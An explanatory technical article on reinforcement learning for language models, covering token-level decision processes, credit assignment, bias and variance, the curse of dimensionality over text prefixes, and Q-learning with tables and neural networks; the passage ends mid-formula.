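# Why reinforcement learning on language models is a hard estimation problem: text states, noisy gradients and sample cost

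## What has to be estimated when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training procedure makes the actions that scored well more likely. Researchers developed most of its methods on games and control problems. From 2019 onwards they also applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, at first with scores from a second network that imitates human preferences. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer later replaced the second network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use such checks successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

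This training depends on averages over every answer the model could give, which are too many for any computer to go through. A training run therefore samples a few answers, scores them, and estimates the averages from the scores. Some averages are much harder to estimate this way than others.

### One problem, a thousand tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the set of tokens it can choose from, and a realistic size is V = 128,000. Given a prompt x, such as a maths problem, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of being the first token of its answer. A sampling program draws one token at random using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

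Suppose the finished answer y has 1,000 tokens, most of them showing the working, with the result in a marked box at the end. A short script extracts the boxed number and compares it with the known solution. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and any answer with 77 in the box gets a reward of 1, regardless of the working.

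Since the model picks one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here the policy π is the rule that gives each next token its probability, which in this setting is the language model itself. The model's weights are θ, the tokens before position t are y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, and T is the horizon, which is 1,000 in the example. The product gets small quickly. If the typical token in an answer had probability 0.9, the whole answer would have probability 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>-46</sup>. Someone could sample answers to this problem for years and never see the same 1,000 tokens twice. The model may still be right three times in ten, because a huge number of different texts end in the correct number.

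Training tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

where 𝒟(x) is the probability of drawing the prompt x, and the inner sum runs over every possible answer. With a reward of 0 or 1, J is just the pass rate p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the prompts. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that nobody can compute this expectation exactly, because there are far too many responses to enumerate. In practice an average over sampled answers takes its place.

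### Text as a decision process

The usual formal model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward, and it requires that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Han and Hu write out the version for text:

- The state is the prefix, s<sub>t</sub> = (x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>): the prompt plus every token so far.
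- The action is the next token, a<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t</sub>.
- The transition appends that token to the prefix.
- The reward is 0 at every step until the end token, and R(x, y) there.

In the running example this means 1,000 decisions, 999 rewards of zero, and then a single 0 or 1.

The transition rule is much easier to handle than in most reinforcement learning, because the result of appending a token is known exactly. A robot that pushes a cup, by contrast, has to learn where the cup goes. The state is much harder to handle. It contains the entire history, which automatically satisfies the Markov condition but makes the number of possible states grow exponentially with length.

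Classical reinforcement learning also tends to discount, so that a reward k steps away counts γ<sup>k</sup> as much, for some γ below 1. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used γ = 0.95 by default. On a task built from film reviews, switching to γ = 1 left the sentiment scores about the same but made the text less natural. But when a model reasons at length in a 1,000-token answer, γ = 0.95 would multiply the final reward by roughly 6 × 10<sup>-23</sup> at the first token. The opening lines, which often set the approach, would then get no usable signal. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback now set γ = 1, and the formulas below do the same.

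Three definitions follow from the decision process. The value of a prefix is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. The Q-value is the expected final reward after choosing a particular token at that prefix and then following the policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R \mid s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R \mid s, a\right], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

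When the reward is 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability that the answer will be correct, as Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. The value of the prompt alone is the pass rate.

Suppose the pass rate on the maths problem is 0.3. After 400 tokens, one answer has set up the right equation, and the model would succeed 60% of the time from this prefix, so V = 0.6. The next token is a sign. The model writes a plus with probability 0.7, after which it succeeds 78% of the time, and a minus with probability 0.3, after which it succeeds 18% of the time. The plus therefore has an advantage of +0.18 and the minus an advantage of −0.42. Advantages always sum to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities, because they are measured relative to the policy's average.

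Appending a token is deterministic and earns nothing before the end, so the Q-value of a token is simply the value of the next prefix. Each advantage is then a step up or down in the probability of success, and over a whole answer the steps add up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = R(x,y) - V^\pi(s_0)$$

A correct answer to the example problem has 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 of credit to divide among its 1,000 tokens, and a wrong one has −0.3. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token should get. The single final reward determines only the total, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists credit assignment as an active research problem for reasoning models.

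### The whole answer as one action

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same training at the level of whole responses as well as tokens. In the response-level view, the state is the prompt, the action is the complete response, and the episode ends after one step. Specialists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull gets its payout at once. The Q-value of a response is then its reward, and the advantage is R − p, one number for all 1,000 tokens.

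Both views have the same objective. They also have the same gradient when the samples come from the current model, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for the response-level view. They reason that partial answers receive no true reward, so modelling them as states complicates the method without adding information. In this view, a sampled answer is one trial with one result, and there is nothing to learn about the environment between the first token and the last.

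The token-level view can assign different values to different parts of an answer. Manvi and colleagues give the example of a response in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result. A method that uses only the outcome rewards every token equally, including the mistake. With good prefix values, training could penalise the mistake and reward the correction. The token-level view also allows rewards before the end of the answer. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, use such rewards to favour faster solutions. Once the solution appears, every further token up to the limit earns 1, so with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 400 earns about 600 and one at token 900 earns about 100.

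The one-step description also assumes that the task has a single turn. When a model exchanges several messages with an environment, treating each message as an action gives an ordinary decision process again, with real transitions between states (*SeeUPO*, 2026). For one maths problem with one final check, the response-level description loses no information in the data. The token-level description is worth the extra work only if the prefix values can be estimated well. According to Lambert, many implementations combine the two by computing one advantage per response and then adding a separate penalty for each token to keep the model close to its starting point.

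### Four things to estimate

The *pass rate on a prompt*, p, is the easiest quantity to estimate. The estimate is the share of correct answers among n samples, and its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 0.11 for p = 0.3 and n = 16. This error doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the answers, so 16 answers of 1,000 tokens each give as much information about p as 16 tosses of a biased coin give about its probability of heads.

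A pass rate estimated from several answers is still not very precise. Lambert describes a common practice of sampling, say, 16 answers to each training problem and keeping the problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time. A problem with a true pass rate of 30% would be dropped about one time in four, because the model would get three or fewer of the 16 answers right.

*The value of each prefix* is the same kind of quantity and can be estimated by the same counting, but a 1,000-token answer contains 1,000 prefixes. Sampling 16 fresh continuations from every prefix would take about 8 million tokens, assuming that the completed answers are also about 1,000 tokens long. The usual shortcut is a critic, a second model trained to predict a prefix's value from its text. Han and Hu describe these values as often difficult to estimate. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement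 Learning with LLMs*, left critics out of their study because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable ones by any general method. By contrast, Manvi and colleagues trained a critic that is also given other sampled answers to the same problem, together with their rewards.

*The policy gradient* is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. A short piece of calculus turns it into an average over sampled answers:

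$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \cdot g\right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The average is over the prompts and the current model's answers to them. The vector g is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely, and the reward R scales it. The average has one entry for every weight in the model, often billions. At a pass rate of 0.3, seven in ten samples contribute nothing to the average in this form, because their reward is zero. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on the same prompt, so that wrong answers also change the weights.

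*A correction for samples from another model* is needed because the formula above holds only if the current model wrote the answers. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why this condition can fail. The software that generates text is built for speed and computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights. The weights may also have changed by the time an answer reaches the training step. The standard correction is to weight each sample by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that produced it. A token that had probability 0.40 at sampling and has 0.42 now gets a weight of 1.05. For a complete answer of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is the product of all 1,000 token ratios.

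The best-known algorithms differ mainly in which of these estimates they rely on:

- Q-learning estimates the Q-value of every possible token at a prefix and picks the highest; it needs no policy gradient.
- REINFORCE estimates the policy gradient from the final rewards of complete answers, usually minus a baseline.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adds a critic for the prefix values, and an importance ratio that it clips so that no single update moves the model too far.
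- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) keeps the clipped ratio but drops the critic; it samples a group of answers per prompt and uses their mean reward, an estimate of the pass rate, as the baseline.

### Bias and variance

An estimate can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased. A scale that is right on average but whose readings vary by about five kilos has variance. Averaging repeated weighings reduces the variance but not the bias.

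The same choice comes up in the middle of the maths problem. Suppose a half-finished answer has a true value of 0.6. One option is to let the model finish it once and use the reward as the estimate. The reward is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.6 over many repetitions, so the estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other option is a critic that always outputs 0.5 for this prefix, which has a bias of −0.1 and no variance. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so it is 0.24 for the single attempt and 0.01 for the critic. Averaging 24 attempts gives the same expected error as the critic, and averaging more gives a smaller one. Whether to use a biased estimate therefore depends on how many samples can be drawn and how large the bias is, and the bias is usually harder to know.

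PPO controls this trade-off with a number λ between 0 and 1. A token's advantage uses the reward the answer finally received when λ = 1, and the critic's value for the next prefix when λ = 0. Intermediate settings of λ mix the two. Training the critic towards its own later predictions is an example of bootstrapping, which lowers variance but lets errors in some of the critic's predictions cause errors in others.

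Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 while training models based on Llama-7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The reward rose steadily with λ, so the noisiest setting, λ = 1, did best. In the same work, plain REINFORCE beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across several models and two datasets. In these experiments, the critic's bias evidently hurt training more than its noise reduction helped. The tasks were chat replies and summaries scored by a preference model, so the result may not hold for long mathematical reasoning.

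A table with a separate entry for every prefix would avoid that kind of bias, since each entry could be a plain average of the rewards that followed that prefix. But each average would need many samples that share the prefix, and most answers soon reach a prefix that no earlier sample has produced.

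## How many states does text have, and why can no table hold them?

In the early 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which solves a long chain of decisions by first solving smaller versions of the problem and storing the results. The table of results can grow too large for a computer to hold. Classical reinforcement learning takes its central equations from dynamic programming and has the same storage problem.

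### What Bellman meant by the curse

Suppose a shop manager chooses one of three order sizes every week for a year. Finding the most profitable sequence of 52 decisions by checking them all would mean comparing about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called this a "price of excessive dimensionality" and blamed it on a demand for too much information. The manager only needs a rule that gives the best order for the current week and stock, because whatever happened earlier, the remaining decisions have to be the best ones from here on. Bellman named this the principle of optimality. With 100 possible stock levels and 52 weeks, the rule fits in a table of 5,200 entries.

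But the table can also get too large. If N variables describe a state and each can take M values, the table needs M<sup>N</sup> entries. Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. Bellman and Dreyfus wrote in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (1959) that three variables with 100 values each, which need a million entries, were already too much for the computers of the day. They proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial and computing each entry when it was needed. With five such variables, 252 coefficients could replace 10<sup>10</sup> entries if the true function was smooth enough for the polynomial to approximate.

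A phone can now hold a table with a million entries, but text has far more variables than any problem Bellman considered. Each token position in an answer is a variable with V possible values, where V is the vocabulary size, so every new token adds another variable.

### Counting the prefixes

For one prompt there is one prefix with no answer tokens, V prefixes with one token, V<sup>2</sup> with two, and so on up to the horizon T. With V = 128,000 and T = 1,000 the total is

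$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^t = \frac{V^{T+1}-1}{V-1} \approx V^T = 128{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{5107}$$

Nearly all of these are full-length answers. (The sum includes sequences that continue after an end token, which are impossible, but excluding them changes it by less than 1%.) Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and there are more possible prefixes of 16 tokens, about a dozen English words, than that.

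Most of these strings are gibberish that no trained model would write, so the count overstates the problem. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic contexts of K tokens as roughly V × b<sup>K−1</sup>, where b is the number of tokens that can plausibly come next and is far smaller than V. But even with only two plausible tokens at each step, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> answers of 1,000 tokens. The number would fall to 10<sup>79</sup> only if b were about 1.2.

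### Backward induction on a small tree

The classical methods are easy to follow on a language with two tokens, A and B, in which every answer has three tokens. This language has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 prefixes, which form a tree with the empty answer at the root and one branch for each possible next token. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) defines the same kind of tree for a real language model, with each token's probability on its branch. In the two-token language, the answer ABB earns a reward of 1 and the other seven answers earn 0.

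Backward induction finds the optimal value V* of every prefix, which is the final reward if all later choices are the best ones. It starts at the leaves and works towards the root:

1. Among the finished answers, V*(ABB) = 1 and the other seven values are 0.
2. Among the two-token prefixes, V*(AB) = max(0, 1) = 1, while AA, BA and BB get 0.
3. Among the one-token prefixes, V*(A) = max(0, 1) = 1 and V*(B) = 0.
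4. At the root, V* = max(1, 0) = 1.

We find the best answer by starting at the root and always moving to the child with the higher value, which gives A, B, B. This method needs no trial and error, but it requires visiting all 15 nodes and knowing the reward of every leaf. For the maths problem with 1,000-token answers, step 1 alone would mean running the answer checker about 10<sup>5107</sup> times.

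Replacing each maximum with an average over the policy's own choices gives the values of that policy. If a coin toss picks every token, the values are 1/2 at AB, 1/4 at A and 1/8 at the root. Always moving to the higher value also leads to ABB here. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that this method finds a correct answer on any such tree with rewards of 0 or 1 at the end, because a prefix has a value above zero only if at least one correct answer lies below it. The theorem assumes exact values, but in real text the value at the root would be the share of all possible strings that are correct, which is far too small to estimate by generating tokens at random. The practical version of their method therefore builds its values from a pretrained model.

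### Q-learning on the same tree

Q-learning does without the full list of rewards. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each unfinished prefix s and token a, which makes 14 entries here, all starting at 0. The learner generates answers, at least partly at random, and after each token it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

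Here s′ is the prefix after appending a, and r is the reward received at that step. The maximum is 0 if s′ is a finished answer. The bracketed term is the difference between the old entry and a newer estimate, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference to add to the entry. The example uses α = 0.5.

If the first answer is BAA, the reward is 0, every entry is 0, and nothing changes. The same is true of every wrong answer until the first ABB, which takes eight answers on average when the tokens are random. The updates for that first success are:

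- Q(root, A) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0, because the entries at prefix A are still 0.
- Q(A, B) stays at 0 for the same reason.
- Q(AB, B) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

On the next ABB, the entry Q(A, B) moves towards the 0.5 stored one step ahead of it, so it becomes 0.25. If three successes come in a row, the entries on the path change as follows:

| Successes so far | Q(root, A) | Q(A, B) | Q(AB, B) |
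|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Each success moves the reward back by only one token, so a 1,000-token answer would have to come up 1,000 times before the entry for its first token changed. Updating the entries from last token to first removes this delay, because the reward then reaches the first token in a single episode. Setting α = 1 keeps the reward at its full size, which is safe here because the same tokens always earn the same reward.

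The learner also has to find ABB by chance before it has anything to store, and a stored value is useful only if the same prefix comes up again. Neither problem matters much on a tiny tree. When He and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning on strings of three letters from A to D, four of which earned a reward, it learned to produce one of the four.

### Chess positions merge and prefixes don't

Dynamic programming saves the most work when many paths lead to the same state. Suppose the reward in the toy language depended only on the number of As in the answer. AB and BA could then share a state, defined by the number of tokens so far and the number of As among them. This would reduce the number of states from 15 to 10. At 1,000 tokens, there would be 501,501 states instead of about 2 × 10<sup>301</sup> prefixes.

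Paths merge in the same way in chess, where different orders of moves often lead to the same position. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the number of games and positions after each ply, which is one move by one player. *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply* gives about 69 trillion games after 10 plies, while *Number of distinct chess positions after n plies* gives 85 billion positions. That is about 810 games per position, and one ply later the ratio is about 2,900. Only 2 billion of the 726 billion positions at ply 11, or 0.3%, can be reached by exactly one sequence of moves, according to *Number of chess positions that can be obtained in exactly one way*.

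In text, every state can be reached in exactly one way, because a prefix records its entire history. Two half-finished solutions may both have derived x = 3, but if one uses "so" where the other uses "thus", they are different states and stay different however they continue. Backward induction therefore has no repeated subproblems whose solutions it could reuse.

The full game of chess is also too large for a table. *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP)* reports John Tromp's upper bound of about 10<sup>46.7</sup> positions, and the number of possible texts exceeds that at ten tokens. But some endgames are small enough. Bellman observed in 1965 that a computer could store the whole state space of an endgame and solve it backwards, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Richard E. Bellman*. An endgame with a handful of pieces has a limited number of positions however long play lasts, whereas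 the number of possible prefixes grows with every token.

He and colleagues treat the tree structure of text as a simplification compared with Atari games, whose states can have several predecessors and can recur. It does simplify their theorem, but it is a serious disadvantage for a table, which Cheikhi and Russo (2023) quantified in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. They compared two ways of estimating the values of a fixed policy. Plain averaging takes the mean of the final rewards that followed a state, while temporal difference learning bootstraps from the estimate for the next state.

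In the paper's leading example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. Plain averaging estimates each version's sales separately, from the few customers who saw that version and went on to buy. Bootstrapping multiplies each version's click rate by the checkout page's success rate, which it estimates once from the customers of all 100 versions.

Cheikhi and Russo proved that, with plenty of data, the ratio of the two methods' squared errors equals a weighted average of the following coefficient over the states s′ that come after s:

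$$C(s,s') = \frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ that come after a visit to } s}{\text{expected visits to } s'}$$

For the web pages, the ratio is about 1/100, since only one customer in a hundred at the checkout came from any given version. In a tree it is always 1, because every path to a prefix passes through all of its shorter prefixes. A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and in a table of prefixes the two methods give identical estimates. The estimates are also identical in the shop if the state at the checkout records which page the customer saw. The theorem covers the values of a fixed policy, but Q-learning takes a maximum over tokens, so it can still leave out bad continuations that a plain average would include.

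Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested the same point on a combination lock with ten steps and two buttons, where a wrong press sends the player back to the start. They trained two small neural networks with Q-learning. The network that received the current position, one of ten values, learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The other received the list of all previous presses and had not opened the lock after 800,000 steps.

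### How soon two answers part

A table could still be useful if the model kept returning to the same few prefixes, but two sampled answers can diverge after a few tokens even when the model strongly favors one token at each step. At any prefix, the probability that two independent samples choose the same next token is the sum of the squared token probabilities. If one token has probability 0.89 and another has 0.11, this sum is about 0.8. If it is 0.8 at every step, two answers share four tokens on average before they diverge, and they share their first t tokens with probability 0.8<sup>t</sup>, which is about 1 in 70,000 for t = 50.

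In a group of 16 answers to one prompt, an average of 15 × 0.8<sup>t</sup> other answers share a given answer's first t tokens. This is about 5 after five tokens, 1 after twelve and 0.2 after twenty. So for roughly 98% of a 1,000-token answer, the table would hold one sample per prefix, and the stored value would be that answer's own reward. Real answers diverge less evenly, since many open with the same stock phrase and then separate quickly. But a long shared opening mostly shows that the model had almost no plausible alternatives there, and a table is least useful at those points.

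### What the theorems assume

The standard measure of difficulty is the number of episodes that an algorithm needs in order to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and horizon H, *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves that for any algorithm with such a guarantee there is a problem that requires on the order of

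$$\frac{S A H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes. Tabular Q-learning has an upper bound that also grows in proportion to S × A, which Kearns and Singh proved for a learner that can query a simulator at any state, as the list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* records. For tables, then, the cost really does follow the number of entries. With 10<sup>5107</sup> states, the other factors hardly matter.

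*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) obtains a bound of the same form by building a hard problem on a tree of actions. The proof requires the tree to be no deeper than a third of the horizon H. For deeper trees the bound becomes exponential in H, and this includes trees of text, which are as deep as the horizon.

A simpler argument also shows the exponential cost. If one randomly chosen leaf among the V<sup>T</sup> leaves of a tree has a reward and all the others have 0, a wrong answer rules out only itself. Even a searcher who never repeats an answer then needs about V<sup>T</sup>/2 attempts on average. This is 4.5 attempts in the toy tree, and again about 10<sup>5107</sup> for the 1,000-token answer. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) uses a binary tree of this kind to show that any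 near-optimal planner may need on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> calls to a simulator.

Their main result is more encouraging because it gives an algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. To choose an action in the current state, the algorithm tries each of the k actions C times in a simulator, then repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It then works backwards, averaging over the C samples of each action and taking the maximum over the actions. The running time is of order (kC)<sup>H</sup>, where C depends on the accuracy required. C doesn't depend on the number of states because the algorithm uses only the average value, which C samples can estimate well even when they describe the distribution of next states very badly.

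Text gains almost nothing from this, because sampling reduces the work of averaging over random outcomes, and appending a token involves no chance. Every branch in text is a choice, and sampling doesn't reduce the work of finding the best one. One sample per action is enough, so C falls to 1 and the complete tree with k<sup>H</sup> leaves remains, as Kearns and colleagues point out for deterministic problems in general. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, looking three tokens ahead already means 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> continuations.

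Under a fixed policy, those choices are random draws, so a few samples are enough to estimate the policy's pass rate. Finding the best of all possible answers would take more samples than anyone could draw in practice.

### Problems with structure

These lower bounds all describe the worst problem in a class, and the hard cases are artificial in that the learner learns almost nothing from a failure. In the needle-in-a-haystack tree, only one text is correct, and an answer with one wrong token gets the same reward of 0 as random typing. In the running maths problem, the pass rate is 0.3, so the model finds a correct text after 3.3 attempts on average. The bounds also assume that the learner starts without knowing which branches are promising.

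Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, show how much particular assumptions are worth. With K actions and no special structure, they prove that some problems need on the order of K<sup>H</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes even with only 2H hidden states. They then assume that moves are deterministic, that the best action depends only on the current observation, and that the learner has a list of N candidate functions, one of which is the true optimal Q-function. The number of episodes falls to the order of

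$$\frac{M K^2 H^6}{\varepsilon^3} \log N$$

where M is the largest number of hidden states at any one step. The number of different observations no longer appears, so it could be infinite. For the running example, K<sup>2</sup>H<sup>6</sup> is still about 10<sup>28</sup>, which is no practical budget but is incomparably smaller than 10<sup>5107</sup>. The result helps with text only if a small number of hidden states can summarise all the prefixes, and nobody has such a summary for open-ended writing.

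In some tasks, a short summary can replace the full history. Yuan and Xie trained the language model Qwen3-4B on grid puzzles, where the current board contains everything that matters. When given the starting board and its own past moves, the model solved about 2% of the Sokoban puzzles and under 1% of the Futoshiki puzzles. When given only the current board, it solved 76% and 75%. A third version, given both the current board and the full history, solved 57% and 44%, so most of the gain came from including the board and the rest from dropping the history. The models had to output each move without written reasoning, because otherwise they tended to track the board in their own text. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary training, where a model can write such a summary itself.

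For mathematics, *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a table of values usable again by grouping prefixes according to the numbers they contain.

Another option is to look for the best policy within a limited family instead of the best of all policies. By a standard inequality, about 2,100 answers from each of 1,000 fixed policies are enough to estimate all 1,000 pass rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That number doesn't depend on V or T. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng extend this kind of comparison to infinite families, where the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the family and not on the number of states. If the policies vary smoothly with a set of parameters, as a language model's do with its weights, the work required for each gradient step grows only linearly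 with the horizon. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that gradient methods may settle on a policy that is far from the best one.

The remaining option is to replace the table with a function that has far fewer parameters, as Bellman and Dreyfus did with a polynomial. Today that function is usually a neural network. But one of the K<sup>H</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> bounds of Krishnamurthy and colleagues holds even when the correct Q-function is among the candidates, so a network that could represent the right values may still need exponentially many episodes to learn them.

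## Does Q-learning work once a neural network replaces the table?

A neural network can estimate the value of a prefix that no earlier answer contained, because it computes the value from the text with weights that all prefixes share. Researchers call this function approximation. Deep Q-learning keeps the update rule of tabular Q-learning but applies it to the network's weights θ. For each recorded step from s to s′, training reduces the squared error

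$$\ell(\theta) = \left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\,\right]^2$$

The maximum comes from the target network, an older copy of the network with weights θ̄. Training refreshes this copy only occasionally, so the target doesn't shift with every update.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind made Q-learning work with a neural network on Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their network took the last four screen images and returned a value for each of up to 18 joystick actions. It learned from random samples of the last million frames. With the same design and settings for every game, it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

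Two screens that differ by a few pixels usually have similar values, which makes generalisation easier. Generalisation is harder with text because a small change can alter the value a lot. In the running maths problem, two prefixes that differ only in a plus or minus sign have values of 0.78 and 0.18.

### Is the maximum over the vocabulary too expensive?

Q-learning can easily take a maximum over 100,000 or more tokens when each action is a single token, though the need for this maximum is a common objection to using it on text. A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, in one pass, just as the Atari network scored every joystick action. A model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and finding the largest of 128,000 scores adds less than 0.001% to that.

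The objection is right for whole utterances, since nobody can score 10<sup>5107</sup> possible answers. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ* that the same limit applies to a sum in many of these methods, which a computer can calculate over the vocabulary but not over all responses. Methods that treat an utterance as one action therefore sample a few candidates and keep the one with the highest Q-value.

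*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared token-level and utterance-level methods on a dialogue task. Its token-level method scored better than its utterance-level version and generated text about four times as fast. CHAI, another utterance-level method, scored about as well as the token-level method after careful tuning but was less than half as fast.

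Exploration is a more serious problem than the maximum. Q-learning usually explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.01, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, enough to ruin most solutions. One reason *QLASS* (2025) gives for not applying deep Q-learning directly to language agents is that random text rarely earns a reward. Sampling from the pretrained model avoids this problem, but then the data contain only what that model tends to write.

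### A thousand steps back from the reward

In a table, updating the entries from the last token to the first carries the reward back to the first token in one episode. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes all positions of an answer at once, so ordinary training updates all 1,000 Q-values in parallel. Each new value is computed from the old value of the next prefix, so the reward again moves back only one token per update. Clavier and colleagues describe this delay for a table of logits and expect neural networks to behave similarly.

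A target network makes the delay longer. The Atari system refreshed its target network every 10,000 updates. On that schedule, a reward at token 1,000 would take about 10 million updates to reach the first token, unless the network generalised from later prefixes to earlier ones.

Errors travel back along the same path. If each of 1,000 bootstrapped steps adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the value at the first token is wrong by 1, the full range of the reward.

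One remedy is to use the rewards of the next n recorded steps before switching to an estimate. This moves the reward back n steps at a time, but it assumes that the learner would continue as the recorded answer did, so a good opening followed by a careless mistake gets a low value. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, saw performance fall as n grew on the longest maze task of a robotics benchmark. They added a penalty whenever the network's value is lower than what a recorded run shows to be achievable. This would suit text because appending a token involves no chance. If a recorded answer earned 1, the optimal value of every prefix in it is exactly 1. But a wrong answer gives no useful lower bound, and on hard problems most answers are wrong.

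### The maximum selects the errors

Suppose two tokens both have a true value of 0.5, and the network independently estimates each as 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 0.6 three-quarters of the time and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55. Taking the maximum therefore overestimates the value by 0.05 on average.

The bias grows with the number of options. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected overestimate is about 0.03 for two tokens, 0.09 for Atari's 18 actions and 0.22 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value to the previous prefix, where taking the maximum again adds another 0.22. After three steps the estimate is about 1.16, higher than any possible reward. The bias in a real network would be smaller, because its errors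 are correlated and most tokens are so bad that even a large error wouldn't make them look best.

Rare tokens make this worse because the network has hardly any data on them. A token that occurs once per million tokens appears about once in 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) explains that when a network outputs one Q-value per token, the output weights for rare tokens receive very few updates, so those tokens' Q-values can be arbitrary. Q-learning then takes the maximum over tens of thousands of these barely trained values.

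The same work finds the problem less severe when the network takes the token as input, as part of the prefix, and estimates the value of the resulting text, because all input tokens share the same weights. This is slower, since comparing every possible next token would take 128,000 passes through the network instead of one, so in practice it works only for a short list of candidates.

Another remedy is a softer maximum that takes the pretrained model's probabilities into account:

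$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

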